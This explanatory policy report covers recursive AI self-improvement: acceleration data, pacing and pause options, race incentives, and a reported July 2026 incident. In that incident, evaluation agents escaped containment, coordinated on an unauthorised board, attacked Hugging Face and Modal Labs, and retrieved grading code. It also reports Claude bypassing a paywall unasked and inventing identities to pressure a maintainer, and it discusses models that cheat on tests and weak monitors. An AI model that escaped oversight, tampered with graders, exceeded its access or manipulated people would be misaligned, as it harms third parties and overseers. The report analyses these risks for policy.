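# Legal and policy options for pacing recursive self-improvement in AI development

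## What recursive self-improvement is and what it would mean to pace it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. For decades it was a thought experiment. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, published figures on how much of their own research AI now does, and leading figures at both called for a slower pace. They worry about an intelligence explosion, in which RSI makes capabilities grow faster and faster, far beyond the pace human researchers could set. Capabilities might then outpace alignment, the ability to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend and to tell whether it does. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which sell the systems they describe and would be subject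 to any rule they propose.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its development starts with pretraining, in which a very large neural network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. After each round, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make its next predictions slightly better. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the result as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple step repeated on a vast amount of computing power, or compute.

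Further training, often called post-training, comes next. In reinforcement learning, an important form of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) says that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, so a company can improve a model substantially without training a new one from scratch.

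Researchers run many experiments around the training runs. They think of a change, write the code to test it, look for bugs and bad behaviour, and put the change into a large run if it works. They also write evaluations, which measure what a model can do and whether it misbehaves. A failure at any of these steps can delay the others, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) sorts AI research and development into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. AI's share of the work varies greatly across these headings and is largest in building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In running experiments, OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly use agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks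 by themselves) to monitor runs and repair research infrastructure. AI does less of the design work, though its share is growing. Claude agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Deciding remains human work. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what agents produced at OpenAI in August, and people there still set priorities and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

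### Three stages of automation

The single phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers very different amounts of automation, and it helps to separate three stages.

In the earliest stage, AI is a tool. A researcher asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and pastes them into a file, which is how Anthropic describes its own practice from 2023 to 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had this kind of help in mind when he wrote in June 2025 of "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025).

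In the next stage, people choose the research problems and judge the results, and AI agents do nearly everything in between. Two OpenAI milestones help show where the industry stands in relation to this stage. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had required at least one human intervention. The second is an "automated AI researcher", still under human supervision, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

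Full RSI is the stage at which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI cannot yet do this. OpenAI says it does not know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely.

The move from human direction to full RSI matters more than the earlier one because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. It holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, the whole process would go at most ten times faster. At Anthropic, human code review already became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Full RSI removes this limit, and the pace then depends on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms. Because the people who slow the loop down also check it, a company that takes them out to go faster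 also loses a safeguard.

Anthropic has used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in two senses. Its June report reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and added that "we are not there yet". Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI was starting to happen across the industry, using the term for the whole loop, including human help. A statute against RSI would forbid the daily work of every leading developer if it used Amodei's definition, but nothing that anyone does today if it used the June report's.

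### From Good's argument to the developers' own statements

The idea of recursive self-improvement dates from 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

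Good's timing was wrong. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that the website Boys Who Cried AI now lists among failed predictions. He also expected the machine's designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. Today's developers have instead got their results by scaling up a training process whose products they do not fully understand.

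Neither mistake undermines the core of the argument, which gives a reason to expect further improvement but no estimate of how fast it would happen. Suppose the first generation of machines takes twelve months to build its successor, and every later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24, so in principle any number of generations would fit into two years. If every generation instead takes twelve months, the number of generations grows steadily and there is no explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, self-improvement can continue but slow down. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats the question of speed as one about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains from the intelligence it puts into improving itself.

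The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had by then argued the point at length with the economist Robin Hanson. Their blog debate of late 2008 fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), where "foom" is slang for a very rapid take-off. Hanson asked readers to imagine a firm, UberTool, that privately uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of the mouse and hypertext, who led a team with the same plan in the 1960s. The team's 1968 demonstration amazed the computing world, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its inventions had never made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders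 and users.

Yudkowsky based his reply on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. An AI that improves AI changes the thing doing the improving, whereas a better text editor leaves its user's brain unchanged. Hanson still saw no greater cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with tools.

Events since then have supported parts of both positions. Anthropic agrees with Hanson that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. But it adds that Claude excels at this work, so agents inside one company could make up much of the large community that Hanson thought necessary. On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI have reached this point at nearly the same time, which looks more like Hanson's crowded competition than like a lone project pulling far ahead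 of everyone else.

In 2026, the people working towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) began to warn about it. Pachocki writes in an essay that he has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI. He directs OpenAI's research towards it because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denies that a great acceleration is the right collective choice. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

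### Pacing, pauses, bans and buffers

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting development. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, instead defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created. The group counts a temporary pause as one way to do this. Amodei does not want a pause, so it is clearer to treat pacing and pausing as separate terms.

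A pause stops a defined kind of AI development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In Anthropic's view, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The scope of a pause matters just as much, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests. The company halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident, while some other research continued. Then in August it restricted work on one class of models, called Astra. Over the following week, Astra's computing power in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

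A ban makes a kind of system unlawful until lawmakers decide otherwise. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support (text reprinted in a Center for AI Safety newsletter). A ban with such conditions is close to a pause without an end date.

A capability buffer is a narrower measure. It is a deliberate gap, in time or capability, between what a developer could build or use and what it actually builds or uses. For instance, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A waiting period is a buffer measured in days, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period in November 2026, according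 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Suppose a company finishes training a new model on 1 March, and the model is much better at AI research than its predecessor.

- **Capability buffer of nine months:** the company may sell the model at once, but its own researchers must work with older ones until 1 December.
- **Pacing by a limit on compute:** the researchers may use the new model immediately, but the company must devote, say, 70% of its computing power to outside customers, so the successor arrives later.
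- **Pause on frontier training from 1 March:** the new model stays in service and work on its successor stops until the pause ends.
- **Ban on systems above a certain capability:** if the model is over the line, the company broke the law by building it and may neither sell nor use it. If it is under the line, nothing changes.

Commentators disagree about whether pacing is enough or a pause is needed. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not avert the danger and the driver has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 after seeing Anthropic's figure of 14 days. His analogy assumes that slowing down does not help the driver see further. Amodei assumes that it does, because researchers can learn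 so much about what goes wrong from present models, unlike those of 2023, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), considers a year or two far too little. He thinks that making the risk very small needs many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

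### Rules on release and rules on internal use

A company can profit from a model by using it internally, including for research, whether or not it ever releases the model. This is called internal deployment. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders did. Recursive self-improvement can happen entirely through internal deployment. One model writes code and runs experiments for the next, which does the same for a third, and the public sees nothing until the company releases a product. A law that requires tests before release would then apply only to the last model in the chain, or to none if the company never releases one.

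AI systems can also cause harm before release, when a duty that begins at release does not yet apply. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents then attacked other companies' systems to raise their score, and got into those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

A government could restrict how companies use their models internally while leaving release unrestricted, though many people would expect the opposite. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing RSI, argues in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced that a company which wants a slowdown and has the best model should give everyone else access to it and not use it for frontier research itself. He claims that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but this holds only as long as no rival uses the model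 to build a better one. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would probably also let the public use models before the company could use them for its own AI research.

Amodei's proposals now cover both. In June 2026 he asked for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November text expressly extends that power to internal training and internal deployment, and Lifland, who quotes the text, supports it on this point.

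Such rules are harder to enforce because the evidence of internal use is inside the company. A release is public, and a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, at least gives regulators a number to check. To enforce rules on internal use, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. That can be hard to decide, since developers have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. This is why there is interest in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei likens them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

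This raises three questions. Does any current law forbid a developer from running the loop internally without end? What could go wrong if competing developers run it without coordinating? If governments or the companies themselves imposed a delay, could alignment research and society catch up during that time?

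## How fast AI is speeding up AI research, and the risks of an uncoordinated race

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic differ widely. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, its researchers guessed in March 2026 that they got about four times as much done, and its models are improving about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be right, because writing code is only part of research, and research is only part of what makes a model better. Of the three, the rate of model improvement is closest to the speed of recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to measure.

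### What the developers measure

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic concedes that the figure "almost certainly" overstates the true productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated how much writing eight times as much code raises a researcher's total output. If each line is worth as much as one written before 2025, the gain from coding agents alone is above 2× in all the standard economic models Kwa applied. That assumption is very uncertain, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

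The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 Anthropic employees, whom the company polled in March 2026 on how much more they produced using Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The poll was informal and opt-in, run on the company's chat service, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

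METR has run an experiment to measure how AI affects developers' speed, which should be more reliable than a survey. Developers may use AI on some tasks but not others. By February 2026, this design was breaking down (METR 2026). Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. METR now thinks its central estimate is probably a poor guide to the real effect.

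Tests on fixed tasks avoid these problems but cover less of the job. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52× figure doesn't mean a real training run would go 52 times faster.

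In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this shortened training as a whole by only 1%. This is the company's best-known example of Gemini models speeding up the training of Gemini models. The figures cover a single optimisation and don't measure how much faster the company's research goes overall.

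Anthropic also tested judgement, which its staff regard as the part of research where people still have the advantage. Its researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions when a colleague had taken a detour. They showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's choice with the human's. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test favoured Claude because the person had gone wrong in every case. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

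*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments so that coding ability does not distort the score. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a common AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. Sherburn estimates that it used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

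This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores, however, performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. The two measures may differ because scores flatten out late in a run, where a slightly better score corresponds to a large increase in compute. Forecasters who use TasteVal therefore have to choose between two very different rates of progress. The benchmark also does not cover the choice of research problem, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks because Sherburn keeps them secret to keep them out of training data.

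### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures shows how fast the models themselves improve. The best outside evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

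METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The last year therefore brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

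The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same. A reader who knows only the public models could still argue this. Mowshowitz also notes that recent additions to the data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

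METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview and credited those gains to human research. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether the jump in early 2026 came from extra training compute or from companies catching up with an older trend. These rival explanations fit the beginning of the acceleration better than its continuation through October. They still matter because the boost from a new training method may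 run out, whereas a feedback loop can sustain itself.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than it would like. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer that Anthropic had made during this period, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

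AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. METR's claim is narrower: it concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely scores on them track ability in messier real work. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The benchmarks are also becoming less informative, since Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of them. In a METR update on public models two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

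### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

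Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of its risk report, which METR also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

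By early November, Anthropic was warning in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, because the statement of 9 November covers only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment looks ahead to Anthropic's research as a whole. The determination is weaker evidence than METR's measurement because it is a forecast by a company that was preparing to sell shares, and investors can take such a forecast as good news as easily as a warning.

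### When does the loop run away?

A single doubling of speed could be the start of an explosion or a one-off step to a higher pace. A small model makes the difference exact. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and suppose that

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b),

where k is a constant. The exponent *a* is what smarter AI researchers add: each time A doubles, they do 2^a times as much useful research. The exponent *b* is how much harder ideas become to find: each time A doubles, the next improvement of the same proportion takes 2^b times as much research. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^(a − b) with every doubling of A, and the time to the next doubling changes by the inverse of that factor.

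If a − b = 0.2, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, with each doubling, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time is 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … months, which stays below 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, however many doublings occur. If a − b = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Software still improves without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling.

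| a − b | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 35 months | about 46 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months | no finite total |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 7.9 months | 121 months | no finite total |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and the time they take differs by a factor of more than three between the top and bottom rows. In the first year or so, the rows are hard to tell apart. There must be some limit to how efficient software can be, so the formula's infinite series is not a prediction, and the formula can at most describe the early part of an explosion.

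Estimates of the two exponents are poor. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio of *a* to *b*, with a central guess of 1.2. Growth explodes if the ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, so their range includes both outcomes, and their central guess is only slightly above 1.

Others have estimated how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, works backwards from the finding of about 2×. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the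 square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone works faster, so Cotra estimates that labour has sped up by perhaps 10× today, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12×.

In April, Anthropic had been more sceptical. It estimated that a fourfold gain in researchers' output would speed up overall progress by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that the same fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75×. If the overall pace rises as a power of researchers' output, Greenblatt's figures imply an exponent of about 0.4 and Anthropic's imply about 0.19. If AI made researchers a hundred times as productive, progress would then be 6.4 times as fast with Greenblatt's exponent and 2.4 times as fast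 with Anthropic's.

### Scarce compute and slow experiments

Compute is the main reason for choosing a low exponent. An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, and even smarter researchers have to wait for chips to do so. In a strict version of this objection, extra intelligence cannot replace experiments at all. Amdahl's law then applies, so if experiments take up 60% of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers would finish it only about 1.7 times as fast.

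In the growth model, scarce compute lowers *a*. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, growth accelerates, as in the top row of the table. If waiting for results cancels half the benefit of smarter researchers, *a* falls to 0.3, *a* − *b* becomes −0.1, and growth slows instead of accelerating. Anthropic lists chip production, electricity grids and the links between chips among the things that could stall the trend, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

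There are several replies to the objection that compute will limit the acceleration. A company can move computing power from its customers to its researchers, at least for a while, if it is willing to give up revenue. Researchers with better judgement also need fewer experiments. TasteVal measures this effect, and a model that reaches an expert's result with less than half the compute has in effect more than doubled the supply of chips for that task. It is unknown whether this carries over from 40 chip-hours to the enormous runs behind a frontier model. Progress in Anthropic's models also sped up without faster growth in training compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which Mowshowitz regrets, so the public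 cannot see the most relevant evidence on the objection. The remaining evidence suggests that compute will not stop the acceleration in the next year, but it is little guide to the years after that, when each further gain may need larger experiments.

Forecasters have nonetheless shortened their timelines sharply. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In the AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November 2026, all the group's forecasters judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research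 at one company, so any uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the forecast. But some recent forecasts have underestimated progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year, and Mowshowitz reckons progress is several months ahead of "AI 2027", the group's much-criticised scenario from 2025.

### What could go wrong

Flaws could pass from one model to the next. A model that helps build its successor may write training data, tests and the programs that score behaviour. If it tends to cheat on tests, it may write tests that reward cheating, and the successor would learn a stronger tendency to cheat. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. It also describes the opposite, in which well-aligned models find better alignment methods than people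 have, or are wise enough to stop. The company says it is least certain about this part of the future.

Oversight may fall behind even if no single model gets worse. At Anthropic, where human code review is already a bottleneck, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on the company's public chat site, but not the rest. When one Claude model reviews code that another wrote, both may also have the same blind spot, and a human reviewer who relies on the automated review will not notice it.

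Misuse becomes more dangerous when capabilities arrive faster than defences. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to secure their systems. Finding flaws is now quicker than fixing them, because every repair takes people and testing. If new models arrive faster, defenders have less time to make repairs before criminals get similar abilities. The same concern applies to biological weapons, surveillance and tailored propaganda. Faster AI research will also produce defensive tools sooner, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

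Power could also become concentrated in a few companies or governments. Anthropic expects a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Today, a leader who wants to do something illegal or extreme needs many employees, officials or soldiers to cooperate, and some will refuse or tell others. An organisation that runs on AI agents needs far fewer people to agree. The risk grows if the most capable systems stay inside the company that made them, because outsiders may not know what the company can do. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies already hold internal models more powerful than the public ones and run them with vastly more compute than ordinary users.

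Institutions that adapt slowly fall further behind as AI progress speeds up. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, the technology will have advanced by two years since drafting began. If the pace of progress doubles, it will have advanced by the equivalent of four years at the old pace. Courts, schools and trade unions have the same problem, and AI cannot bring an election forward or reveal a drug's effects over decades in a weekend. Some of these delays also protect people, because they slow the spread of dangerous uses as well as the response to them.

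The severity of these risks is disputed. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, while Mowshowitz expects that full recursive self-improvement on the present schedule would probably kill everyone. Both judgements could be correct because they concern different systems, which is why the speed of self-improvement matters so much to the argument.

### Why each developer may race

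A simple game shows why the people who run the leading companies might not slow down, even if they accept some or all of this list. Two developers, Alpha and Beta, each choose whether to pace their research or to race. The first number in each cell is Alpha's payoff and the second is Beta's, and higher is better.

| | Beta paces | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alpha races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

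If Beta paces, Alpha gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, because racing gives it the lead. If Beta races, Alpha gets 0 by pacing, because it loses its customers and influence, and 1 by racing. Racing is better for Alpha in both cases, and the same is true for Beta. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty for racing worth more than 1 point, such as a fine or a lost licence, would make pacing the better choice for each developer whatever the other does. The penalty has to apply to both developers, and someone has to be able to detect racing. A promise to pace does not help, since each developer would gain by breaking it.

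The true payoffs may make cooperation easier. If the leaders fear that an unchecked race could end in disaster even for the winner, racing alone may be worth less to them than pacing together. For example, mutual pacing might be worth 4, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and pacing alone 0. If a developer believes its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pacing is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. No fine is then necessary, but the developers need a way to check on each other, which is the purpose Amodei gives for embedded evaluators.

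The companies' statements fit both versions of the game. Pachocki is steering OpenAI towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which is how a player who expects the other side to race would reason. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as a player in the second game would. It also warns that whoever carries on quietly during a pause "could inherit the lead". The race already affects what the public can know. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. Eleven months later, Anthropic blacked out METR's best evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

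Real developers differ somewhat from Alpha and Beta. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward the other's restraint. They have reputations with customers, staff and governments, and Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. A company with a comfortable lead can also accept some delay. But coordination is harder with more than two developers in more than one country, and a developer that is behind has the most to gain from continuing while the others slow down.

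### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The main real case of AI agents escaping their developer's control is the break-out from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI has added that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

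Amodei now wants to pace the frontier for two reasons, this incident and the acceleration itself. He says the agents acted as a collective, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment might take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No measurement supports his estimate, though the acceleration makes the short timeline easier to believe.

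The agents were taking a test, not building a successor, so the incident is not an example of runaway self-improvement. It is still relevant to recursive self-improvement because developers also use automated scoring to train and select models. Agents that can access the grader could corrupt the signal the next model learns from.

One can also see the incident as a single company's failure. OpenAI chose the evaluation, built the enclosure meant to isolate the agents, and was responsible for monitoring them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. California is suing the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.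 On this view, the remedy is better security and liability for the company at fault, and other developers have no reason to slow down.

Amodei rejects the view, pointing to similar though less severe incidents across the industry, including at his own company. Bot Mutiny lists two that involved Claude. In one, an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. In the other, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a British government test to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code; the government's institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI and has an interest in regulation that suits Anthropic, but here he is admitting a fault at his own firm. The evidence supports dividing the blame. OpenAI was responsible for the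 weak containment, and better engineering could have prevented the break-in. But models from at least two companies show a tendency to break rules in pursuit of a goal, and penalizing one company would not remove that tendency from the other's models.

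## United States law in force: California, New York and general liability

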